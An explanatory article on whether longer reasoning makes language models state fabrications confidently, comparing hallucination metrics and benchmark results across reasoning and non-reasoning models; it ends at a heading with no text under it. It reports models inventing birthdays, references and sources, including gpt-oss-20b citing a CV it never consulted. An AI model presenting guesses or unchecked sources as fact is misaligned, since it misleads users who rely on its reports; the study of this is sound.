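# Does longer reasoning make language models more likely to state fabrications with confidence?

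## What counts as confident fabrication, and how it is measured

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now train many of them to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 50% on a 2025 American mathematics competition exam with reasoning set to low and 93% with it set to high. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies in which, on plain factual questions, models of this kind invented facts more often than models that answer at once.

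The models in such studies usually differ in much besides the length of their reasoning, so length isn't necessarily the cause. Researchers also count invented facts in several ways, and two of these can give opposite results for the same set of answers.

### From tokens to a reasoning trace

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 of them. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; at zero, it always picks the most likely one.

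The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. In pretraining, the first stage, they adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, they shape how it answers. The weights come to store many facts during training. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights alone, without a search engine or document, and a closed-book question is one it must answer from that knowledge.

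When a language model fails to recall a fact, its answer can look just like a correct one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model produces a date because the question calls for one, whether or not its weights favour the right one. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on this kind of error. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

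A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Wang and colleagues write this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces a trace T and an answer A. The model generates T token by token, the same way it generates A, though the gpt-oss models label T as part of an "analysis" channel, separate from the "final" channel meant for users. The model then predicts A from text that includes T. An intermediate claim is a factual statement made within the trace. If the trace contains such a claim, for example that a certain chemist won a prize in 2005, the model continues from it much as it would from a line in the user's question.

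Users could get ordinary chat models to write out their reasoning by asking, and adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough. Reasoning models do this unasked because developers have trained them to, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that earned a reward more likely. Often the reward depends only on the final answer and ignores the reasoning trace, in which case it is called an outcome reward. Most reasoning models differ in training from the chat models they were built from, but Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure.

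### Three questions inside "longer reasoning"

If a reasoning model invents more dates than a chat model, longer reasoning may not be the cause. One model was trained to reason and the other was not, and they may also differ in size, training text and the rest of their post-training. The test conditions can differ too. Under the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, non-reasoning models normally run at temperature 0 with at most 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models run at temperature 0.6 with as many output tokens as their makers allow.

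Some models let researchers turn reasoning on or off, so the same weights can be tested on the same questions both ways. This removes most of the confounding, but it only compares no reasoning with some reasoning, and any effect may not continue as reasoning gets longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that turning thinking on can help even where further thinking adds little.

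Testing whether longer reasoning affects confident fabrication requires running the same model at two or more levels of reasoning effort, the setting or budget that governs how long it reasons. The method for changing effort depends on the model. The gpt-oss models take an instruction such as "Reasoning: low", while Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For open models with neither option, Zhao and colleagues used budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop reasoning. Forcing a model past its own stopping point is fairly different from raising its effort setting, so the two may not give the same result.

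Confusing these comparisons leads to mistakes. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond beyond the limits of their knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. But a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low. Someone who saw only the first result would probably have blamed the length of the reasoning.

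The "off" and "low" reasoning settings have also become hard to tell apart. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test of models current in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 tokens of thought at low effort, and the reported count for Gemini 4 Argon was zero. Providers count these tokens differently, so "low" on one model may not correspond to "low" on another.

### What separates fabrication from other errors

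A fabrication is a specific false claim that a model produces without support in its training data or in the material a user supplied. Most researchers write "hallucination" instead, and they disagree about what it covers. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define it by source. Output that is inconsistent with the training data is an extrinsic hallucination, and output that is inconsistent with the input is an intrinsic one. They treat truth about the world as a separate matter, which they call factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the competing taxonomies and adopts the view that hallucination and factuality are different things.

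Bang and colleagues illustrate the distinctions with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 might, in late 2024, name the 2021 Tokyo Games as the most recent. That answer is wrong because it is out of date, but the training data supported it, so it is not a fabrication. A model that says the latest Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, has fabricated. A third kind of error can occur when a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document. This kind of error concerns how a model handles its input, and closed-book questions do not test it.

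Errors of logic are also different from fabrications. Wang and colleagues reproduce a well-known puzzle about a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls and half of the golf balls blue. A model that answers "8 blue golf balls" has skipped a step but invented nothing. Closed-book tests of recall include few questions that could produce such errors. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic classifier over one such test, and it marked only 3.7% of the questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps.

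The condition about training data is hard to check, because outsiders can rarely search what a developer trained on. Researchers therefore count wrong answers to closed-book questions as a proxy for fabrications. This count includes mistakes that the model learned from its training data, such as an error on a web page, and misses guesses that happen to be right. Questions about things that do not exist avoid much of this problem. For example, Bang and colleagues ask about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, so a model that describes its collection must be making the description up. Counting wrong answers seems good enough for comparing one model with itself at two effort levels, since the model has learned the same mistakes in both runs.

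### Counting wrong answers

Suppose a grader sorts the responses to a set of closed-book questions into *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, such as "I don't know". These counts give four rates.

- Accuracy is c / (c + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination ratio is i / (c + i + a), the share of all questions that it gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues use this one.
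- The error rate among attempted answers is i / (c + i). It is the complement of what Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, call "correct given attempted".
- The Omniscience hallucination rate is i / (i + a), the share of wrong answers among questions that the model did not get right. It comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who also put partly correct answers in the denominator.

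Imagine a model that answers 100 questions at low effort and then the same 100 at high effort.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 25% |
| Hallucination ratio | 20% | 45% |
| Error rate among attempts | 50% | 64% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 25% | 60% |

The high setting is more accurate, but it also more than doubles the number of false answers. Both changes occur because the model answered 30 questions on which it had abstained at low effort. If its original 40 answers stayed the same, it lost nothing it could recall at low effort, and the 30 new answers comprise 5 right and 25 wrong, an error rate of 83% on the newly attempted questions.

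Now suppose the 30 new answers had been as accurate as the old ones, with 15 right and 15 wrong. The error rate among attempts would have stayed at 50%, but the hallucination ratio would still have risen from 20% to 35%, and the Omniscience rate from 25% to 54%. Both of these rates depend on how often a model answers as well as how accurate its answers are, so a rise in either does not by itself show that the model's recall has worsened. The error rate among attempts is better evidence about recall, though it can also rise just because the newly attempted questions are harder.

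The Omniscience rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so it is a poor guide to how often a user will see a false answer. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has an Omniscience rate of 100% but a hallucination ratio of 10%.

Benchmark authors also like to have a single score, and the choice of score can change which effort setting looks better. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and "correct given attempted". The imaginary model's F-score rises slightly at high effort, from 28.6% to 29.4%, so high effort is the better setting by this measure. They acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing. For a model scoring this low, any guess with better than about a one-in-seven chance of being right raises the expected score. Their alternative gives a point for each right answer, nothing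 for an abstention and a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues adopt that scheme with a penalty of one point, scaled so that scores run from −100 to 100. On their index, the imaginary model falls from 0 to −20 at high effort.

Long answers need a different measure because a biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, both true and false. Claim precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number extracted from the answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) computes it with VeriScore, an automatic method in which a language model extracts the checkable claims, enters each into a search engine, and judges whether the results support it. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 80%. A model could score 100% by stating only three safe facts, so VeriScore also rates helpfulness by comparing the number of supported claims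 with the number expected for the topic. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the same method for long answers from reasoning models. Because precision depends on whether the search finds support, an obscure true claim that the search fails to confirm lowers the score as much as a fabricated one.

### How the main tests grade an answer

SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks "Virgil van Dijk" incorrect, and does the same for a response that names Weghorst but adds, while apologizing for being unsure, that van Dijk also scored.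 Wei and colleagues rechecked 1,000 questions and estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions, corrected reference answers and set an explicit acceptable range for numerical answers. They also graded hedging more strictly, counting a response that lists several candidates as not attempted unless it settles on one. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on this version, so it is useful only as a closed-book test. A related test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only answers that Wikipedia supports, on the reasoning that models were probably trained on them.

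PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI (2025) reported PersonQA results for o3 and o4-mini in the models' April 2025 system card, and these results have featured in the debate since. The card describes the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but the older model o1 has an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. Both figures must be shares of all questions, because shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%. This is consistent with the gpt-oss card, where OpenAI defines the hallucination rate by whether the model answered incorrectly. PersonQA's "hallucination rate" is therefore a hallucination ratio and cannot be compared with an Omniscience rate.

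AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000. A grading model sorts answers into four classes. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty is not attempted. A response that admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names also counts as not attempted. The grader can be strict about detail. It is instructed to mark "1.5" incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library, although such an answer is hardly a fabrication.

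The instructions to the model matter about as much as those to the grader. Jackson and colleagues told models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer only when sure, but had to drop that request for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it led them to abstain on more than 80% of questions. One sentence in a prompt can evidently change the hallucination ratio substantially, so ratios from tests with different prompts are not comparable.

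These tests also favor difficult questions. SimpleQA's writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. So a hallucination ratio of 45% on such a test does not mean that 45% of everyday factual answers are false.

### What "confident" can mean

The rates above measure confidence only in the sense that the model answered when it could have abstained. Most of the evidence on reasoning and fabrication concerns this kind of confidence.

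In ordinary speech, confidence depends more on tone. "She was born in 1931" sounds surer than "possibly 1931", but SimpleQA's grader marks both as incorrect if the year is wrong, so its statistics don't show the difference. A precise answer can also sound confident. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been more honest.

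Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess and a percentage for how likely it was to be right. This allows a test of calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct.

Token probabilities measure a model's confidence without relying on what it writes about itself. If the model gave the tokens of "1931" a high probability, it was confident in that sense, even if it hedged the answer in words. But probability can spread over several wordings of one answer, which makes a firm answer look doubtful. Token probabilities can also mislead in reasoning models, because the model predicts the final answer from text that already includes the trace. Once the trace has reached 1931, the model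 can give "1931" a probability close to 1, even if a second run would have reached 1934. Wei and colleagues used another method that avoids this problem. They asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as the measure of confidence.

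## Error rates of reasoning and non-reasoning models

Much of the concern about reasoning models comes from the PersonQA results that OpenAI published in April 2025. The older model o1 answered 16% of the questions wrongly, compared with 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Willison (2025), who reproduced these figures on his blog, found the doubling from o1 to o3 interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines.

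If every response that was neither right nor wrong was an abstention, the published figures are enough to work out the rest.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (hallucination ratio) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate among attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% |

Out of every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. o3 also got a larger share of its attempts wrong, but o1 had presumably skipped the questions it found hardest. If o3 did only as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional ones right. OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, and attributed o4-mini's result to its size, because smaller models know less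 about the world.

All three of these models reason, so the best-known evidence that reasoning models fabricate more comes mostly from comparing reasoning models with each other. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first, had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 19%, between the rates of o1 and o3.

### Long answers

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta, makes a better-matched comparison, between two reasoning models and chat models of the same size from the same developers. The models answered six collections of prompts that call for long answers, such as biographies. Average claim precision was 51.4% for the chat model Qwen-2.5-32B and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. It was 10 percentage points lower for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for the chat model DeepSeek-V3.

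The models in each pair are the same size, so size cannot explain these gaps. Chen and colleagues suspect that training does. Developers had trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, which gave them no reward for writing an accurate biography. To test whether a model could learn to reason more factually, Chen and colleagues trained one with a reward for supported claims. It still wrote a long chain of reasoning before each answer, but its hallucination rate was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than that of the model they started from, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. A long reasoning trace therefore doesn't have to come with a high error rate, but the experiment changed both the training and the reasoning, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

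### Questions that have no answer

Abstention is hard to detect in long answers because a model can leave out a doubtful fact without saying so. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention directly in AbstentionBench (2025), a collection of many kinds of questions that a model should decline to answer. *PhantomBench* summarizes their result as showing that fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

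Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen's *PhantomBench* tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Software recombines parts of real terms and names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". It then discards any that appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, leaving 62,411 invented concepts. The basic questions ask whether the concept exists, what it means, when it originated, and where it was discovered or took place. Any response other than an abstention counts as a hallucination.

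The finding that reasoning models hallucinate more is based on two such models, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When asked what an invented term means, gpt-oss-20b at low effort supplied a meaning 55% of the time, and the DeepSeek model did so 67% of the time. Two models that don't reason before answering had lower rates, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But Gemma 3 12B, another non-reasoning model, had the highest rate on this question, 87%.

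The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. When asked whether an invented term exists, gpt-oss-20b at low effort was wrong only 4% of the time, less often than any of the six non-reasoning models in the main comparison. But when asked where such a term was discovered, it named a place 73% of the time. The model could evidently detect many invented terms, but often failed to do so when the question assumed they existed.

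At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b invented meanings for 41% of terms instead of 55%, and places for 44% instead of 73%. These figures cover only the runs that reached a final answer. At medium and high effort, the model often hit the token limit before answering. What it would have answered in those runs is unknown, so the improvement could be smaller or larger than it looks.

Differences in model size probably explain only part of the gap. The six models in the main comparison have 7 to 12 billion parameters, fewer than either reasoning model, and larger models sometimes did worse in this test. Llama 3's error rate on the meaning of terms rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion, and Qwen 3's rose from 8% at 14 billion to 14% at 32 billion. But the DeepSeek model, also at 32 billion, had an error rate of 67%.

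A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment either. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. An abstention can also contain a fabrication. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B said no such event was well documented, then described a derailment near Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found made-up or incorrect information in 17% of them.

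### Claims with citations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code, and had another language model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in the coding tasks, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then looked up the source, read the full text where it could, and marked the claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. A coding response failed if it contained even one invented package, function or argument.

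This standard is strict because even a true claim fails if the model attaches it to a paper that doesn't contain it. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The rates are therefore much higher than on older tests. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. In their own test, GPT-5 with thinking turned on had a rate of 65%.

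Thinking generally reduced hallucinations, though not by much. GPT-5's average hallucination rate across the four fields fell from 71.8% without thinking to 64.8% with it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve, with 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it. Two other open-weight models, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7, which the team ran only with thinking, had higher rates than GPT-5 without thinking. Fan and colleagues conclude that thinking has to be "effective" to help. That may be right, but it is hard to test if the only evidence of effective thinking is a lower hallucination rate.

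On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46% with no reasoning, and 29%, 34% and 26% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout, but its answers became more detailed as effort increased. The judge extracted 1,184 claims from its answers at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, of which roughly 550 and 650 were hallucinated. Someone reading a whole answer would therefore see more false statements at high effort, even though they make up a slightly smaller share of the claims.

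In a smaller experiment by the same team, reasoning didn't reduce abstention in every model, which complicates the result from AbstentionBench. The team asked short questions about 350 items, some invented and some real but obscure, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with thinking than without it, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often with it. The models also handled invented items better than obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because obscure works leave some trace in the training data, so a guess about them might be right, while invented works leave none.

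### Answers about supplied material

Several of the comparisons that people cite against reasoning models measure something other than recall. The company Vectara, for example, ranks language models by how faithfully they summarize documents, and a model does badly if its summaries contain statements that the document doesn't support. Such errors matter to anyone who uses a model to condense reports, but the model is given the facts and doesn't have to recall them. Vectara has replaced its original test with a larger and harder one meant to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

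The two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. The University of Hong Kong scored models separately on factual accuracy and on faithfulness to the material and instructions, with higher scores for fewer errors. With thinking, Claude 4 Opus's score rose from 64 to 73 on facts but fell from 96 to 92 on faithfulness. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro also gained three points on facts and lost four on faithfulness. These are small differences in two pairs of models, so they may not mean much. OpenAI's o3 scored only 49 on facts, below the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but a perfect 100 on faithfulness.

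o3 also did well in *HalluWorld* (2026), where an artificial world determines which statements are true. On the hardest grid-world tasks its average hallucination rate was 15.5%, lower than that of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. Turning thinking on reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 from 19.5% to 17.8%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.9%. The model with the notorious PersonQA result thus seems to be unusually good at keeping to facts that it doesn't have to remember.

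### Scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience is the most useful recent source on recall because Artificial Analysis runs it on nearly every new model and publishes several measures. Readers can use its net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) and its hallucination rate to calculate figures that the company doesn't highlight. For example, a model with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% must have answered about 59 questions in a hundred correctly and 5 incorrectly.

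The table applies this to some leading models, all of them reasoning models. The counts are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model and test version | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, v1 | 54 | 41 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5, v1 | 65 | 22 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
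| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 |

The Gemini 3 Pro figures are from November 2025, when the model had the best net score of 40 models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, although it almost never declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon later took the lead on version 1.1. The questions changed between versions, so the two rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, Google's models went from about 41 wrong answers per hundred to about 5, almost entirely by declining to answer more often, while the number of right answers changed little.

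Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in version 1 of its benchmark and set a record for accuracy. Its hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, although it gave only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions. It also gave about two more right answers, so the two models' net scores were level. The hallucination rate rose by more than two points because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which were only about 33 in a hundred.

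Published results for the newest models cover accuracy more than willingness to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on version 1.1 of the test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest net score on version 1, at 44. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking now gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, so developers who want to rank higher still have reason to favor models that answer rather than abstain.

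Reasoning models therefore have some of the lowest and some of the highest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, which has a hallucination rate of 88%, is also a reasoning model. Such a large difference between one company's reasoning models within a year would be hard to explain if reasoning itself made models more likely to fabricate with confidence.

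The low rates can't be credited to reasoning either. On version 1, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. A model that small has little knowledge, so it can only have reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong. Any model can get a low rate this way. Some of the strongest reasoning models of 2026 combine a low rate with a great deal of knowledge, which seems to be new.

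### Invented references

References are a good test of fabrication because a work either exists or doesn't. They were also among the first things people noticed chat models making up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites reports that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Neither was a reasoning model, so a large part of the improvement came before long reasoning.

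The newest models may have nearly stopped inventing references. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study by Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague. They took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described, and the latest models hardly ever cited nonexistent works.

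Other evidence from the same autumn is far less encouraging. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best model fabricated 10.2% of its references and the worst fabricated 98.4%. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated, and only 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic detail. The fake references were generally new and rarely ones that already circulate in the literature, which suggests that the models were making them up rather than copying errors from their training data.

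These results can probably both be true. Queen and his colleague reused published prompts, which may have been in newer models' training data, while producing biomedical references requires exact recall of obscure titles, authors and years. The biomedical sample also includes small open-weight models alongside flagship systems, so its average for models released in 2026 may not reflect how the best of them perform.

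A real reference can also accompany an invented claim. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking cited a faulty reference for 28% of its claims, and misdescribed the cited work's content in 74%. With web search, these rates fell to 6% and 52%. Claude Opus 4.5 with search did better, but still misdescribed its sources in 30% of claims. If fake references disappear, users will lose one of the easiest ways to spot an unreliable answer, and may trust the remaining fabrications more.

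### Why these comparisons cannot isolate length

In tests by Fan and colleagues, model size, model generation and web search each changed hallucination rates more than thinking did. Within OpenAI's models, turning on thinking lowered the average rate by 5 to 7 points. Going from GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to the full-sized one lowered it by 13 points, as did going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Web search lowered the rate by another 16 points for GPT-5.2 with thinking, and by 30 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a large, recent reasoning model that can search with a small, older chat model that can't would therefore show a huge advantage for reasoning, most of which would come from the other differences. Comparing a small reasoning model with a large chat model, which is roughly what people do when they compare o4-mini with GPT-4.5, would make reasoning look less helpful than it is.

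Refusal policy may matter most on closed-book tests. Developers decide in post-training how confident a model must be before it answers, and they don't publish that threshold. A developer might make a new reasoning model answer more often because users dislike refusals, or less often because a benchmark penalizes wrong answers. Either choice would change the hallucination rate even if recall stayed the same. Readers can see some of this effect in PersonQA and AA-Omniscience results, which include accuracy alongside the hallucination rate, but not in rankings that publish only one rate.

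Outsiders can't hold training data constant. Two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on different books, websites and versions of Wikipedia, and newer training data is more likely to include the answers to older tests. The pairs of models in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the reasoning models were trained further, which could have changed both what they recall and how they answer.

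A commercial system's answers may not all come from one model. Anthropic's service sends some questions flagged by its safety filters to another model. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, which is larger than the accuracy gap between many of the leading models.

Even within one model, more detailed reasoning can come with more detailed final answers, and each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references on the legal questions without reasoning and 920 at high reasoning effort. Short questions with a single answer avoid this problem because the model has to name only one date or person, however long it reasons.

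## The same model given more time to think

Comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the models also differ in training, size and refusal policy. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each of 14 reasoning models the same closed-book questions at several reasoning lengths. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers for several models, in one case by 25 percentage points. Most of the new errors they traced were on questions the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less.

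### The experiment

The questions came from three tests: 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of the FACTS benchmark, and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. For example, one FRAMES question requires a model to recall the year Pablo Picasso died and then name the Pink Floyd album that came out that year. The models had no search tool.

The levels of reasoning differed by model.

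- **Effort setting:** GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b ran at low, medium and high effort, and Grok-3 mini at low and high.
- **Thinking budget:** Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had between 256 and 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 1,024 and 4,096.
- **Budget forcing:** Two Qwen3 models and three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 forced extensions.

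GPT-4o mini graded the responses. In a sample of 300, it disagreed with human annotators twice.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. Both Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but no more when it grew to 2,048.

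The share of wrong answers moved more. The table gives the clearest changes on SimpleQA.

| Model | Change in reasoning | Change in hallucination ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | over 8 times longer | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | over +15 |
| o3-mini | over 8 times longer | +12 |
| GPT-5 | over 8 times longer | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | over −12 |

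Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination ratio also rose by more than 5 points on every test. Most of the other models showed no consistent trend. With 800 questions, the margin of error is up to about 3.5 points, so Grok-3 mini's improvement on SimpleQA could be partly chance. But its ratio also fell by 8 points on the FACTS questions.

### More answers, or less accurate ones

A model can give more wrong answers because it answers more questions or because its answers are less accurate. In the notation used earlier, with *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions:

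i / (c + i + a) = (c + i) / (c + i + a) × i / (c + i)

hallucination ratio = answer rate × error rate among attempts

At low effort, GPT-5 got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong. It therefore answered 56.3% of them, and 26% of those answers were wrong. At high effort, the share of questions it got wrong was about 9 points higher, but its F-score stayed at around 52%, which implies that the share it got right rose by only two or three points. So it must have answered roughly 68% of the questions and got roughly 35% of those answers wrong. Both increases would be expected if GPT-5 had begun to attempt harder questions.

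Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning level but not at another, and checked whether the other response was right or an abstention. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, the share was over 85%. Where errors became rarer, the models had mostly switched from wrong answers to abstentions. Grok-3 mini abstained on 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8%.

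One of these questions was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then said it didn't know. At high effort, it considered several more years and answered 2005. The right year, 1993, appears in neither trace. In the longer trace, the model also cited a CV and a membership list that it had no way to look up. Wrong answers generally turned up earlier in the longer traces.

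The 95% figure is a little less striking than it looks. gpt-oss-20b gets few questions of this kind right, so nearly all its new errors have to come from questions it previously declined to answer. The same count would be more informative for GPT-5, which got many right, but the analysis didn't include GPT-5.

Extra computation doesn't always make a model answer more often. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked five models each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. This lowered the hallucination ratio of all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Abstentions again accounted for most of the change. Wrong guesses probably split the vote because they differ from run to run, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai did. A single long trace involves no vote, and a guess that appears early in it becomes part of the text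 the model continues from.

### Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

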